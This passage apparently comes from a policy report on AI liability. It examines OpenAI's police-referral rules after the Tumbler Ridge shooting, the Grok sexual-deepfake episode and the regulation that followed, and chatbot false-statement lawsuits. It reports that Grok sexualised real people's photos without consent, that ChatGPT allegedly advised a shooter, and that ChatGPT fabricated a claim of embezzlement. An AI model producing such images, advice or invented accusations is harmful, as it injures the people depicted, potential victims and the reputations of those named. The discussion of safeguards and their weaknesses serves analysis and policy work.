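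In 2025, Anthropic's privacy policy let the company disclose personal data when it judged this necessary to protect the health and safety of the user or anyone else. Meta's rules for Facebook and Instagram said it would work with law enforcement when it believed there was a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. Neither policy required the danger to be imminent, so under its written rules either company could have reported an account like Van Rootselaar's more easily than OpenAI could.

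But none of the three companies promised to report every case that met its description. Anthropic's wording is the broadest and least informative, because it permits almost any report about safety and requires none. Anthropic does make such reports, and it reported the Florida woman's messages in September 2026. In June 2025, OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside the United States and the EU also permitted disclosure to protect the public, as Tom's Hardware notes. The policy therefore allowed OpenAI to call the police.

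### What changed afterwards

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria several months earlier with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers can now recognise a risk of imminent violence even if the user has not discussed a target, a weapon and a time. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

The work on these criteria therefore started before the shooting, but the company had already closed the case when it banned the user. O'Leary's letter does not mention a review of old bans. Whenever a company loosens its reporting criteria, it could reread the most serious cases it declined to report. This would take little work, because reviewers have found those cases before.

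OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. The Canadian police can tell whether the contact exists, but outsiders can't check the thresholds unless OpenAI publishes figures. In April, Sam Altman apologised for the failure to alert the police, but British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient".

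Canadian authorities wanted more than a company protocol. Solomon said in April that Canada's AI Safety Institute was assessing OpenAI's safety procedures and that all options were open. The Government of British Columbia (2026) asked the federal government for standards that would apply to every AI company in Canada, including clear thresholds for reporting credible risks. The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation. The Brandon Sun's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company asked a court to review the order.

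Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, also favours a legal duty. He told OPB that the case shows the risk of letting companies regulate themselves (*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). A law could give all companies the same threshold for reporting and protect them from lawsuits over honest mistakes. It could also lead them to report nearly everything, if the penalty for missing an attacker were much larger than the penalty for reporting an innocent person.

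### The lawsuits in California

The mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived severe gunshot wounds, sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March 2026. Her lawyers then dropped that suit and sued in California with other families. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) reports that they did so because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and because in most cases the relatives of a wrongfully killed child can recover nothing under British Columbia's compensation act.

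British Columbia and the local school district filed their own suit in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. They accuse OpenAI and Altman of negligence, supplying a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. The province wants punitive damages, changes to ChatGPT, and compensation for its costs, including a replacement for the school, which never reopened. Like the Raines, it blames the Model Spec for telling the model to assume good intentions.

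The province's negligence claim is probably stronger than its claim that OpenAI aided the crime. To prove that a company aided a crime, a plaintiff generally has to show that it knew about the crime and substantially helped. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim under a federal terrorism law that Twitter had aided an attack in Istanbul, partly because the platform had treated terrorists' accounts much like any others. ChatGPT allegedly gave this user tailored advice, which is closer to help, but OpenAI could have known that she talked about shootings without knowing that she would carry one out. To prove negligence, the plaintiffs need to show only that OpenAI owed a duty to the victims, acted unreasonably and so contributed to the deaths.

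Even then, they have to show that a referral would have made a difference. The province claims that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the attack. But the RCMP had already visited the home over mental-health concerns, and had at some point seized firearms there and returned them to their lawful owner. The alleged accomplice's lawyers claim that one of the returned guns was used at the school (Global News, *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge*). The RCMP said in February that it had never seized the main weapon, and no court has settled the matter.

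OpenAI can use this history to argue that the police knew Van Rootselaar was troubled and still did not stop her. The plaintiffs can argue that officers would have taken a report about her conversations more seriously because they already had a file on her. A report that reached them before they returned the guns might have led them to keep the guns.

*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported that OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss by mid-September. The company also wants the cases heard in British Columbia, where the families could recover much less. In November, when there were 41 suits, it argued that the First Amendment protects the conversations, that it had no duty to call the police and that ChatGPT is an online service, not a product. On 17 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is due to hear the request to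 move the cases.

On 3 December Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's chat logs, with narrow redactions of material such as tactical advice about making weapons. OpenAI had cited the police investigation, provincial privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, as reasons to keep the logs secret. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Corley found no specific reason strong enough to keep all the logs secret, and that OpenAI had not shown that the act applied to ChatGPT.

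The act would have done little to prevent a referral in any case, because it lets a provider disclose messages when the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death. If the act does not cover chatbots, users have less legal protection than many probably assume.

### The Florida State University suits

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. OPB reports that the accused gunman allegedly consulted ChatGPT for advice. OpenAI faces a criminal investigation by Florida's attorney general, in addition to the suits by survivors and victims' families.

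The Florida plaintiffs fault the system for failing to detect a threat. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the system did detect one, and people then decided how serious it was. The Florida suits therefore depend more on the design of the chatbot and its detection software: whether the user's questions looked suspicious, and whether a reasonable developer would have connected them. OpenAI argues that established law does not recognise the claims, Mathur-Ashton reports. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, who are suing in California, can also point to a specific decision, the people who made it and the information they had.

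If courts hold companies liable only for threats that their staff have seen, a company could reduce its legal risk by switching off its classifiers or no longer employing reviewers. Courts can avoid rewarding this by asking whether the company's monitoring was reasonable for the type of product, as well as whether it ignored a warning. But a general duty to look for threats would require companies to scan far more private conversations than a duty to act on threats already found.

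### The therapist's duty to warn

People generally have no legal duty to stop someone else from committing a crime. California's best-known exception comes from a killing in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

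In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that the relationship between therapist and patient creates a duty to third parties. A therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The psychologist in the case did contact the police, which is a reason not to rely too much on one telephone call.

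Mark Stacey, whose wife died at Tumbler Ridge, invoked this duty in October 2026. According to Field and Infobae, OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Courts have recognised duties of care in other relationships too, so the reply is correct but does not settle the question. The best argument for extending the duty is that OpenAI, like a therapist, heard things in private that the potential victims could not hear, and could act on them with little effort.

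The comparison with therapists fails in several ways. A therapist meets patients, asks follow-up questions and is trained to judge danger, while a reviewer reads text from a stranger who may be writing a novel. A therapist may have 50 patients, whereas ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. The law also gives therapy strong confidentiality, with a narrow exception for the duty to protect. Chatbot conversations lack this legal confidentiality, so a company breaks a weaker promise when it reports one.

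The lack of a named victim is an even bigger problem for the plaintiffs. In 1980 the same court refused to extend the duty when a young offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood. A California statute now limits therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. If Van Rootselaar never mentioned the school, a human therapist who heard the same things might not have been liable for the deaths there either.

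### How low should the bar be?

The argument for a low bar is that a mistaken report usually subjects an innocent person to an unpleasant police visit, while failing to report a real threat can lead to deaths. By the time a company considers a referral, its staff have read the conversation, so the user has already lost some privacy. The police can also check for weapons, earlier complaints and a history of violence, which the company's reviewers can't.

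But a low bar for reporting would affect many more people than it protected. Suppose reviewers find 2,000 accounts a year as alarming as this one, and four of these users will attack someone. If the company reports them all, the police will visit 1,996 people who would have hurt nobody. If a stricter test cuts the reports to 100 but still includes two of the attackers, the company reports only 98 harmless people but misses two attacks. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies can replace them with real ones.

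Some reports will harm the user. Armed officers sometimes injure or kill people in a mental-health crisis, and a false report can make someone lose a job or custody of a child. A company with users in nearly every country cannot assume that each police force will use a report only to prevent violence, so its rules should let reviewers refuse to contact a force that is likely to abuse the information.

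People may also stop confiding in chatbots. Someone with violent thoughts may want help controlling them, and a chatbot that recommends treatment could make an attack less likely. There is some evidence of this effect from therapy. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that state laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims had raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients said less or therapists avoided dangerous patients. He compared states over time, so other differences between them may explain part of the increase. Chatbot users may also react differently from therapy patients.

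Finally, monitoring for murder creates tools that a company or government can use for other purposes. Once software scans every conversation and a team can contact the police directly, extending the monitoring to drugs, immigration or political protest takes only a change of policy. A written rule limiting the monitoring to a narrow purpose would help, provided the company had to announce any extension.

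A reasonable threshold for reporting would be a credible danger of serious violence, as judged by people trained to assess threats, even if the user has not named a victim or a date. OpenAI's revised criteria come close to this, though they keep the word "imminent". For less serious cases, the company could restrict the account, watch for the user's return and offer local help. It should also publish how many users it reports each year, in which countries, and how often the police found a real danger. It should not publish the exact signs reviewers look for, because a user planning an attack could avoid them.

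## Grok: sexual images of people who did not consent

In the last days of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised pictures. Grok posted many of the results publicly. Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok, and X belongs to the same group, so one business both developed and deployed the chatbot.

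A model's ability to alter photographs has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A developer may need to test whether the language model behind Grok would help with weapons, but an image tool that digitally undresses people could pass every such test. California's definition of catastrophic risk counts deaths, serious injuries and property damage, so it would not cover humiliation, however many people were affected.

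### How X responded

On 29 December, X introduced a feature for altering photographs of real people, according to The Independent. In early January, X's Safety account warned that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe* reports that Grok's media tab, which displayed its pictures, disappeared.

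On 9 January X limited the feature to paying subscribers. A subscriber leaves a billing record, which may deter some people, but the tool still did the same things for anyone who paid. X did not announce technical restrictions on undressing people in images until 14 January, 16 days after the launch.

Even then the restrictions were incomplete. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app could apparently still undress real people. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised pictures even when users told it the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

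### Three million images in 11 days

The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit organisation. It took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced between 29 December and 8 January, as The New York Times (2026) reports. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the count: with the help of AI, CCDH classified 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised. Grok made about 4.6 million images in the period, so the estimated total is:

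4,600,000 × 12,995 / 20,000 ≈ 3,000,000

CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which implies about 23,000 in all.

The sample was large enough that, at 95% confidence, sampling error could move the total by only about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is less certain because it depends on 101 cases, and sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

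Misclassification could cause a bigger error. If the AI wrongly labelled 5% of the harmless images as sexualised, the total would be about 80,000 too high, and a larger sample would not correct this. Judging whether a person in a picture is under 18 is even harder than judging whether the image is sexualised.

The 3 million images also include some that harmed nobody. CCDH counted images of people in swimwear and underwear as well as more explicit ones. It did not examine the prompts, so it could not tell whether an image was an altered photograph of a real person or a picture of an invented one, or whether a real person had agreed to be shown that way. Users could also make many images of the same woman, so the total is not the number of victims.

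Two other analyses broadly support CCDH's findings. The New York Times examined 525,000 images from the first week of January, using one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. The Decoder reports that this led to an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, close to CCDH's figure of almost two million. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of these people, 81% appeared to be women and 2% appeared to be 18 or younger. Even if only one in ten of CCDH's 3 million images showed a real person who had not consented, that would be 300,000 images.

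### The people in the pictures

The woman in an altered photograph did not write the prompt and may never have used Grok or had an X account, since users can take a picture from a school website or a family album. Some of the women did have accounts and had accepted X's terms for posting photos, but that does not mean they consented to strangers digitally undressing them, and a child cannot consent to that at all.

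As in the Soelberg case, safeguards aimed at the user would not help the victim. She may first hear of the picture from a colleague, and then has to find each copy before she can report it.

X's warning relied on punishing users after the event, which may deter people who use their own names but does little to deter anonymous users. A developer can't tell from a photograph whether its subject has consented, so the practical rule is to refuse to undress any real person. That would inconvenience some swimwear sellers, artists and adult performers who want to edit pictures of themselves, but this seems acceptable.

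### Safeguards for image systems

A developer can start by removing images of child abuse and other sexual images from the training data, so that the model draws such things badly or not at all. Filtering is not a complete solution, because a model can combine things it learned from separate, harmless pictures.

After training, the system can refuse prompts, and a safety classifier like the one in Anthropic's baseline can block the worst requests. Users can disguise what they want in innocent words, so a company whose system edits real photographs also needs to check the images. One classifier can check the uploaded photo for a real person, especially one who may be a child, and another can check the result before anyone sees it. The system can withhold the result if the person is wearing much less than in the original.

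These checks would have suited Grok well because so many of the images were sexualised. Suppose an output check had caught 99% of the 3 million sexualised images and wrongly blocked 1% of the other 1.6 million. It would have blocked 2.97 million sexualised images and 16,000 others, so more than 99% of its blocks would have been correct. But 30,000 sexualised images would still have got through, and X would have needed ways to deal with them.

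Child-protection organisations keep databases of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and a platform can compare each upload with them. This matching cannot stop the first appearance of a newly generated image, because its fingerprint is not yet on file. Once someone has reported the image, the platform can block further copies.

Watermarks, hidden signals that mark a picture as AI-made, can help investigators find out which tool produced it. They do little for the woman in the picture, who suffers even if everybody knows it is fake. Limits on posting are more useful to her. Grok could reply publicly beneath her own post, where her friends and employer might see the picture. If it had delivered pictures privately, users would at least have had to take another step to publish them.

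Fast removal is the last safeguard. In its codes of practice, the British regulator Ofcom recommends reporting tools that are easy to find and moderation teams with enough staff and training.

Public information does not show how xAI filtered its training data or whether X compared uploaded photos with known abuse images. But Grok made millions of sexualised pictures, so its refusals and image checks can hardly have been working well. X added restrictions within about two weeks, so it could probably have added them before the launch. The table shows what is known about each safeguard and what remains of it when a developer publishes a model's weights.

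| Safeguard | Grok on X before 14 January | If anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Not known | Remains, but users can retrain the model on what the filter removed |
| Refusing prompts | Weak | Users can remove it |
| Checking photos and results | Weak or absent | Users can leave it out |
| Matching known images | Not known | Only the platforms where people post can still do it |
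| Watermarks | Not known | Users can often remove them |
| Limits on posting | Weak, since Grok posted in public | Only platforms can impose them |
| Fast removal | Under investigation by Ofcom | Only platforms can do it |

### When the model is public

xAI could change Grok for everyone at once because the image tool ran on its own computers. A developer loses that control when it publishes a model's weights. People can run the model on their own machines without any filter, and can fine-tune it to draw a particular person.

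To measure how often people do this, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Almost all were made to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person, and about 80% were small add-ons to an existing model, which an amateur can make cheaply and quickly.

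The researchers then took 15,349 versions of the popular open model families Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and the larger site Hugging Face, and labelled them by hand. They identified 2,083 as deepfake models, 96% of which depicted women. Deepfake models made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion versions and 29% of the Flux versions. Flux had come out only in August 2024, and uploads of "Celebrity" models rose sharply that month.

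The word "Celebrity" is misleading. More than 1,000 of the models had Instagram tags, and one depicted a woman with fewer than 10,000 followers. Someone with no public life could also be a target, because making a model requires only a modest number of photographs.

Hawkins and colleagues chose not to generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they can't say how many of the models produced sexual pictures. About 14.5% of the models had the tag "sexy" and only 0.2% the tag "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such words. The number of downloads also doesn't show how many images people made, since someone may download a model and never use it, or use it to make thousands of pictures. The count also excludes models that people keep to themselves or share privately.

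The study suggests that the sites hosting these models are now the best place to intervene. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown, yet it hosted almost 200 of the deepfake models in the sample. Civitai's rules dealt mainly with the pictures on its pages, so a user could upload a model capable of making sexual pictures as long as the sample images were decent. But Civitai strictly prohibited realistic depictions of minors, and the researchers found no models on the site that were designed to produce them.

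Only 2,804 users had uploaded all the "Celebrity" models on Civitai, and one of them had uploaded 975. Banning the most active uploaders would remove a large share of the supply. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after the study, but it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

### Investigations of X and xAI

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, gave it four days to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties at issue under the UK's Online Safety Act, which include assessing risks before making a significant change to the service, preventing users from seeing intimate images shared without consent, and removing illegal content swiftly. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a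 court to block the site.

The duty to assess risks in advance fits this case best. A company that lets strangers alter photographs of women should expect some users to ask for nudity, even without testing for novel dangers.

On 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). It could therefore investigate X, where the pictures appeared, but not xAI, which built the tool. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the internet or produces pornography. Many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside the act.

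Later that month Ofcom announced an audit in which its researchers would use their own accounts to test X and Grok. On 14 October it said the case had reached the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law. It had found that some users who had not verified their age could still reach pornography on X. Because X had since changed its systems, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and how X handles complaints, The News International reports. Ofcom had not yet fined X over Grok.

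In May, X agreed with Ofcom on targets for how quickly it would review reports of hate and terrorist content. Its first quarterly report, which Ofcom (2026) discussed in its October update, showed that it had met them. A similar commitment for sexual images would let outsiders see how long victims wait for X to review their reports. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

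In January, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. Later that month, the Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also began an investigation in January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that Britain's privacy regulator also opened a case. Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, temporarily blocking Grok.

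App stores may have as much influence as regulators. According to a letter reported by NBC News and cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its store over the deepfakes. Apple can carry out such a threat in a day, but nobody holds it accountable for applying its rules consistently.

### The Take It Down Act

The main US federal law on these images is the Take It Down Act of May 2025. It criminalizes knowingly publishing, or threatening to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, whether the image is real or a realistic AI-made one. The maximum prison sentence for publishing is two years if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a minor.

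Since 19 May 2026, the act has also required platforms to remove such images on request. This requirement applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host users' content. The person shown, or someone acting for them, must send a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that the person shown did not consent to it. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the requirement.

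When the Grok images spread in January, the criminal part of the act was in force but the removal duty was not. The duty would have helped people who found their pictures, though the 48 hours it allows for removal is a long time on a social network. Engadget derives a rate of 190 sexualised images a minute from CCDH's estimate, and at that rate Grok would have made about 550,000 more in 48 hours.

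Under the act, an image counts as intimate only if it shows certain uncovered parts of the body or sexual conduct, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini generally does not qualify. Making an intimate image without publishing it is not a crime under the act. The act does not require developers to prevent their models from making such images, and a private image app that hosts no public posts may not count as a platform. It is also unclear who "knowingly" publishes a picture that a chatbot posts at a user's request.

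Free-speech groups worry that platforms will remove too much. A platform may face a penalty for leaving up an illegal image but faces no liability for removing lawful content in good faith. With 48 hours to decide, many will remove anything somebody complains about. The act has no specific penalty for false requests, so a politician could file one to suppress an embarrassing but lawful picture. The short deadline is still justified for intimate images, because more copies can be made each hour an image stays online, but a penalty for deliberate abuse would make it safer.

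### The EU ban

On 2 December 2026, the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban is part of the EU AI Act, which legislators amended in July through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

The ban would be unworkable if it covered every model capable of producing such an image, since almost any good image model can be made to do so. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the tests that narrow it. A provider, the act's term for a developer that puts a system on the market, breaks the rule in either of two situations:

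- The system's intended purpose is to make this material.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. The act generally places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal ends, so punishing an individual user will mostly be a matter for national criminal law.

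The second situation is the relevant one for a general tool like Grok. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) lists legislators' examples of safeguards: cleaning the training data, refusal training, filtering outputs, restricting uses, detecting abuse, and acting on reports. The law firm concludes that a provider relying on its terms of use alone would struggle to show that its safeguards were adequate, so X's initial warning to users would probably not have been enough. Grok as it was in early January would very likely have broken the rule wherever its pictures exposed intimate parts, but this law may not cover swimwear pictures, just as the American one does not.

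| | Take It Down Act | EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | May 2025 (crime), 19 May 2026 (removal) | 2 December 2026 |
| Whom it binds | People who publish the images, and platforms that host them | Developers and deployers of AI systems |
| Main duty | Remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request | Keep a system off the market unless it has adequate safeguards |
| Who has to act first | The person in the picture | The developer |
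| Maximum penalty | Prison for publishers, civil penalties for platforms | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

For small and medium-sized companies, the EU's maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. That may be too little to deter a tiny firm whose only product is an app for digitally undressing people, if it can close and reopen under another name. Removing such apps from stores and search results may work better. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they prevent these apps from spreading on their services. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, and victims can complain to them or go to court.

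A second rule, which took effect on the same day, requires companies whose generative AI systems were on the EU market before August 2026 to mark the systems' output as AI-made in a form that software can detect.

Open models will be the hardest cases. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover banned practices, so someone who publishes a system designed to undress people can't rely on it. The developer of a general model like Flux has a stronger defence, because it can argue that fine-tuning by a user is a "significant technical modification". That argument is weakened by Hawkins and colleagues' finding that amateurs can fine-tune models cheaply and quickly. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027.

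## Air Canada and OpenAI: who answers for a chatbot's false statements

A chatbot can also do harm by getting a price, a rule or a person's history wrong. Two early decisions on whether a company is liable for such errors reached opposite results. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong advice from the chatbot on its website. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit over ChatGPT.

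Neither system posed much catastrophic risk. Air Canada's chatbot was answering questions about fares in November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the airline never told the tribunal what kind of software it was. The ChatGPT conversation took place in May 2023, and even that year's leading models fell below Anthropic's threshold.

### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page stating that customers could not claim the fare after they had travelled.

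Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the refund within a week. After months of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. He treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

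- **Duty of care:** Air Canada owed Moffatt one because it was selling a service to a customer.
- **A false or misleading statement:** The airline's own web page contradicted the chatbot.
- **Negligence:** Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- **Reasonable reliance:** Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
- **Loss:** Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

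Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the company's website and that the company was responsible for everything on it. The argument would have been weak even if Moffatt had talked to a person, since businesses are generally responsible for what their employees tell customers.

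Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages should have been C$20 higher, because the decision contains two addition errors, both in the airline's favour.

The airline also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so Rivers did not decide whether a well-drafted term could have protected it. In a 2024 post on *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the lawyer Barry Sookman described the decision as an incremental development of the law on automated tools. Business Law Today points out that the decision did not come from a court. But the reasoning is simple, and other companies would struggle to explain why it should not apply to them.

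### The invented embezzlement

Mark Walters hosts an American radio show about gun rights. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint and received an accurate summary. He then gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link, but after several more requests it produced a summary anyway. According to this second summary, the suit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money as its treasurer.

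None of this was true. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and already had the real complaint. Within about an hour and a half, he established that the summary was false, and he never published it.

Defamation is a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation with other people. In the United States, a private person generally has to prove at least negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds that would each have been enough:

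- **No statement of fact:** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact.
- **No fault:** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done, and did not rebut an expert who described OpenAI's efforts against such errors as industry-leading. He was also a public figure and could not show actual malice.
- **No damage:** Walters admitted that he had suffered none. He had not asked OpenAI for a correction either, which Georgia law requires before a claimant can recover punitive damages.

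The warnings helped OpenAI on the first two grounds. In its 2023 brief, OpenAI quoted a notice below ChatGPT's text box that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". OpenAI also told customers in its terms of use to check the output, and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not read the document.

Walters objected that a company should not escape liability with "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers", and compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). This is a good objection to a general rule that disclaimers prevent liability, but it is weaker in this case because Riehl had much better reasons for doubt than a disclaimer. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Eric Goldman suggests that lawsuits of this kind would be over if warnings alone were enough,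 but he thinks Walters's case was too weak to establish that they are.

Walters also claimed that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it made things up. Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been. A clinic at New York University had proposed a middle way, urging her to ask whether OpenAI could have used a design that would have prevented the error, as Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025) reports. That seems the better question. ChatGPT had already answered that it could not open the link, so a safer design would have given the same answer when Riehl repeated his request.

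### Why the outcomes differ

| | Moffatt v. Air Canada | Walters v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant | A deployer, over a statement about its own fares | A developer, over a statement about a stranger |
| Claim | Negligent misrepresentation | Defamation |
| Who read the answer | The claimant | A journalist |
| Did the reader believe it? | Yes, and bought two tickets | No |
| Warnings | The decision mentions none | Several |
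| Loss | C$650.88 | None |

The most important factors were probably whether someone believed the chatbot's false statement and whether that caused a loss. Moffatt would have had no loss to compensate if he had noticed the conflicting page and stayed at home. If Riehl had believed ChatGPT and published the story, Walters could have lost sponsors and listeners, and Cason could not have dismissed the case so easily.

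The type of claim matters because misrepresentation law protects people who rely on a false statement, while defamation law protects the person the statement is about. Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation, was not part of the conversation and could not have corrected what the chatbot said about him.

Air Canada could also have prevented its chatbot's error much more easily than OpenAI could prevent ChatGPT's. It knew its own refund rule and could have checked the chatbot's answers against it, whereas OpenAI cannot check in advance every claim that ChatGPT might make about every living person. Developers may still deserve to lose some cases, particularly when they also deploy the model and present its answers to the public as information.

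### Google in court

Google does both with AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over summaries that said the state's attorney general was suing it for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River says that no such suit existed and that none of the sources Google cited contained the claim. One customer allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the summary, even though Wolf River's chief executive had told him it was false.

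Wolf River puts its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million, but these figures remain allegations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) rates the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones, because the company does not appear to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in January 2026 because Google had applied too late.

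Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements from its AI tools, including false claims that women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had shot a man. Google replied that Starbuck had deliberately misused the tools to produce the statements and could not name anyone the statements had misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*).

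Judge Meghan Adams let *Starbuck v. Google LLC* continue on 24 July 2026 (Adams, 2026). She held that the Walters decision did not help Google at this stage, because Cason had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence. Delaware law does not require proof that readers believed a statement. Adams also could not assess Google's warnings without knowing their wording or who had seen them.

She had to accept anything Starbuck alleged that was possible, including his claim that the false statements reached 2,843,917 people. That figure came from Google's own AI, which may have invented it too, since chatbots don't normally have access to other users' conversations.

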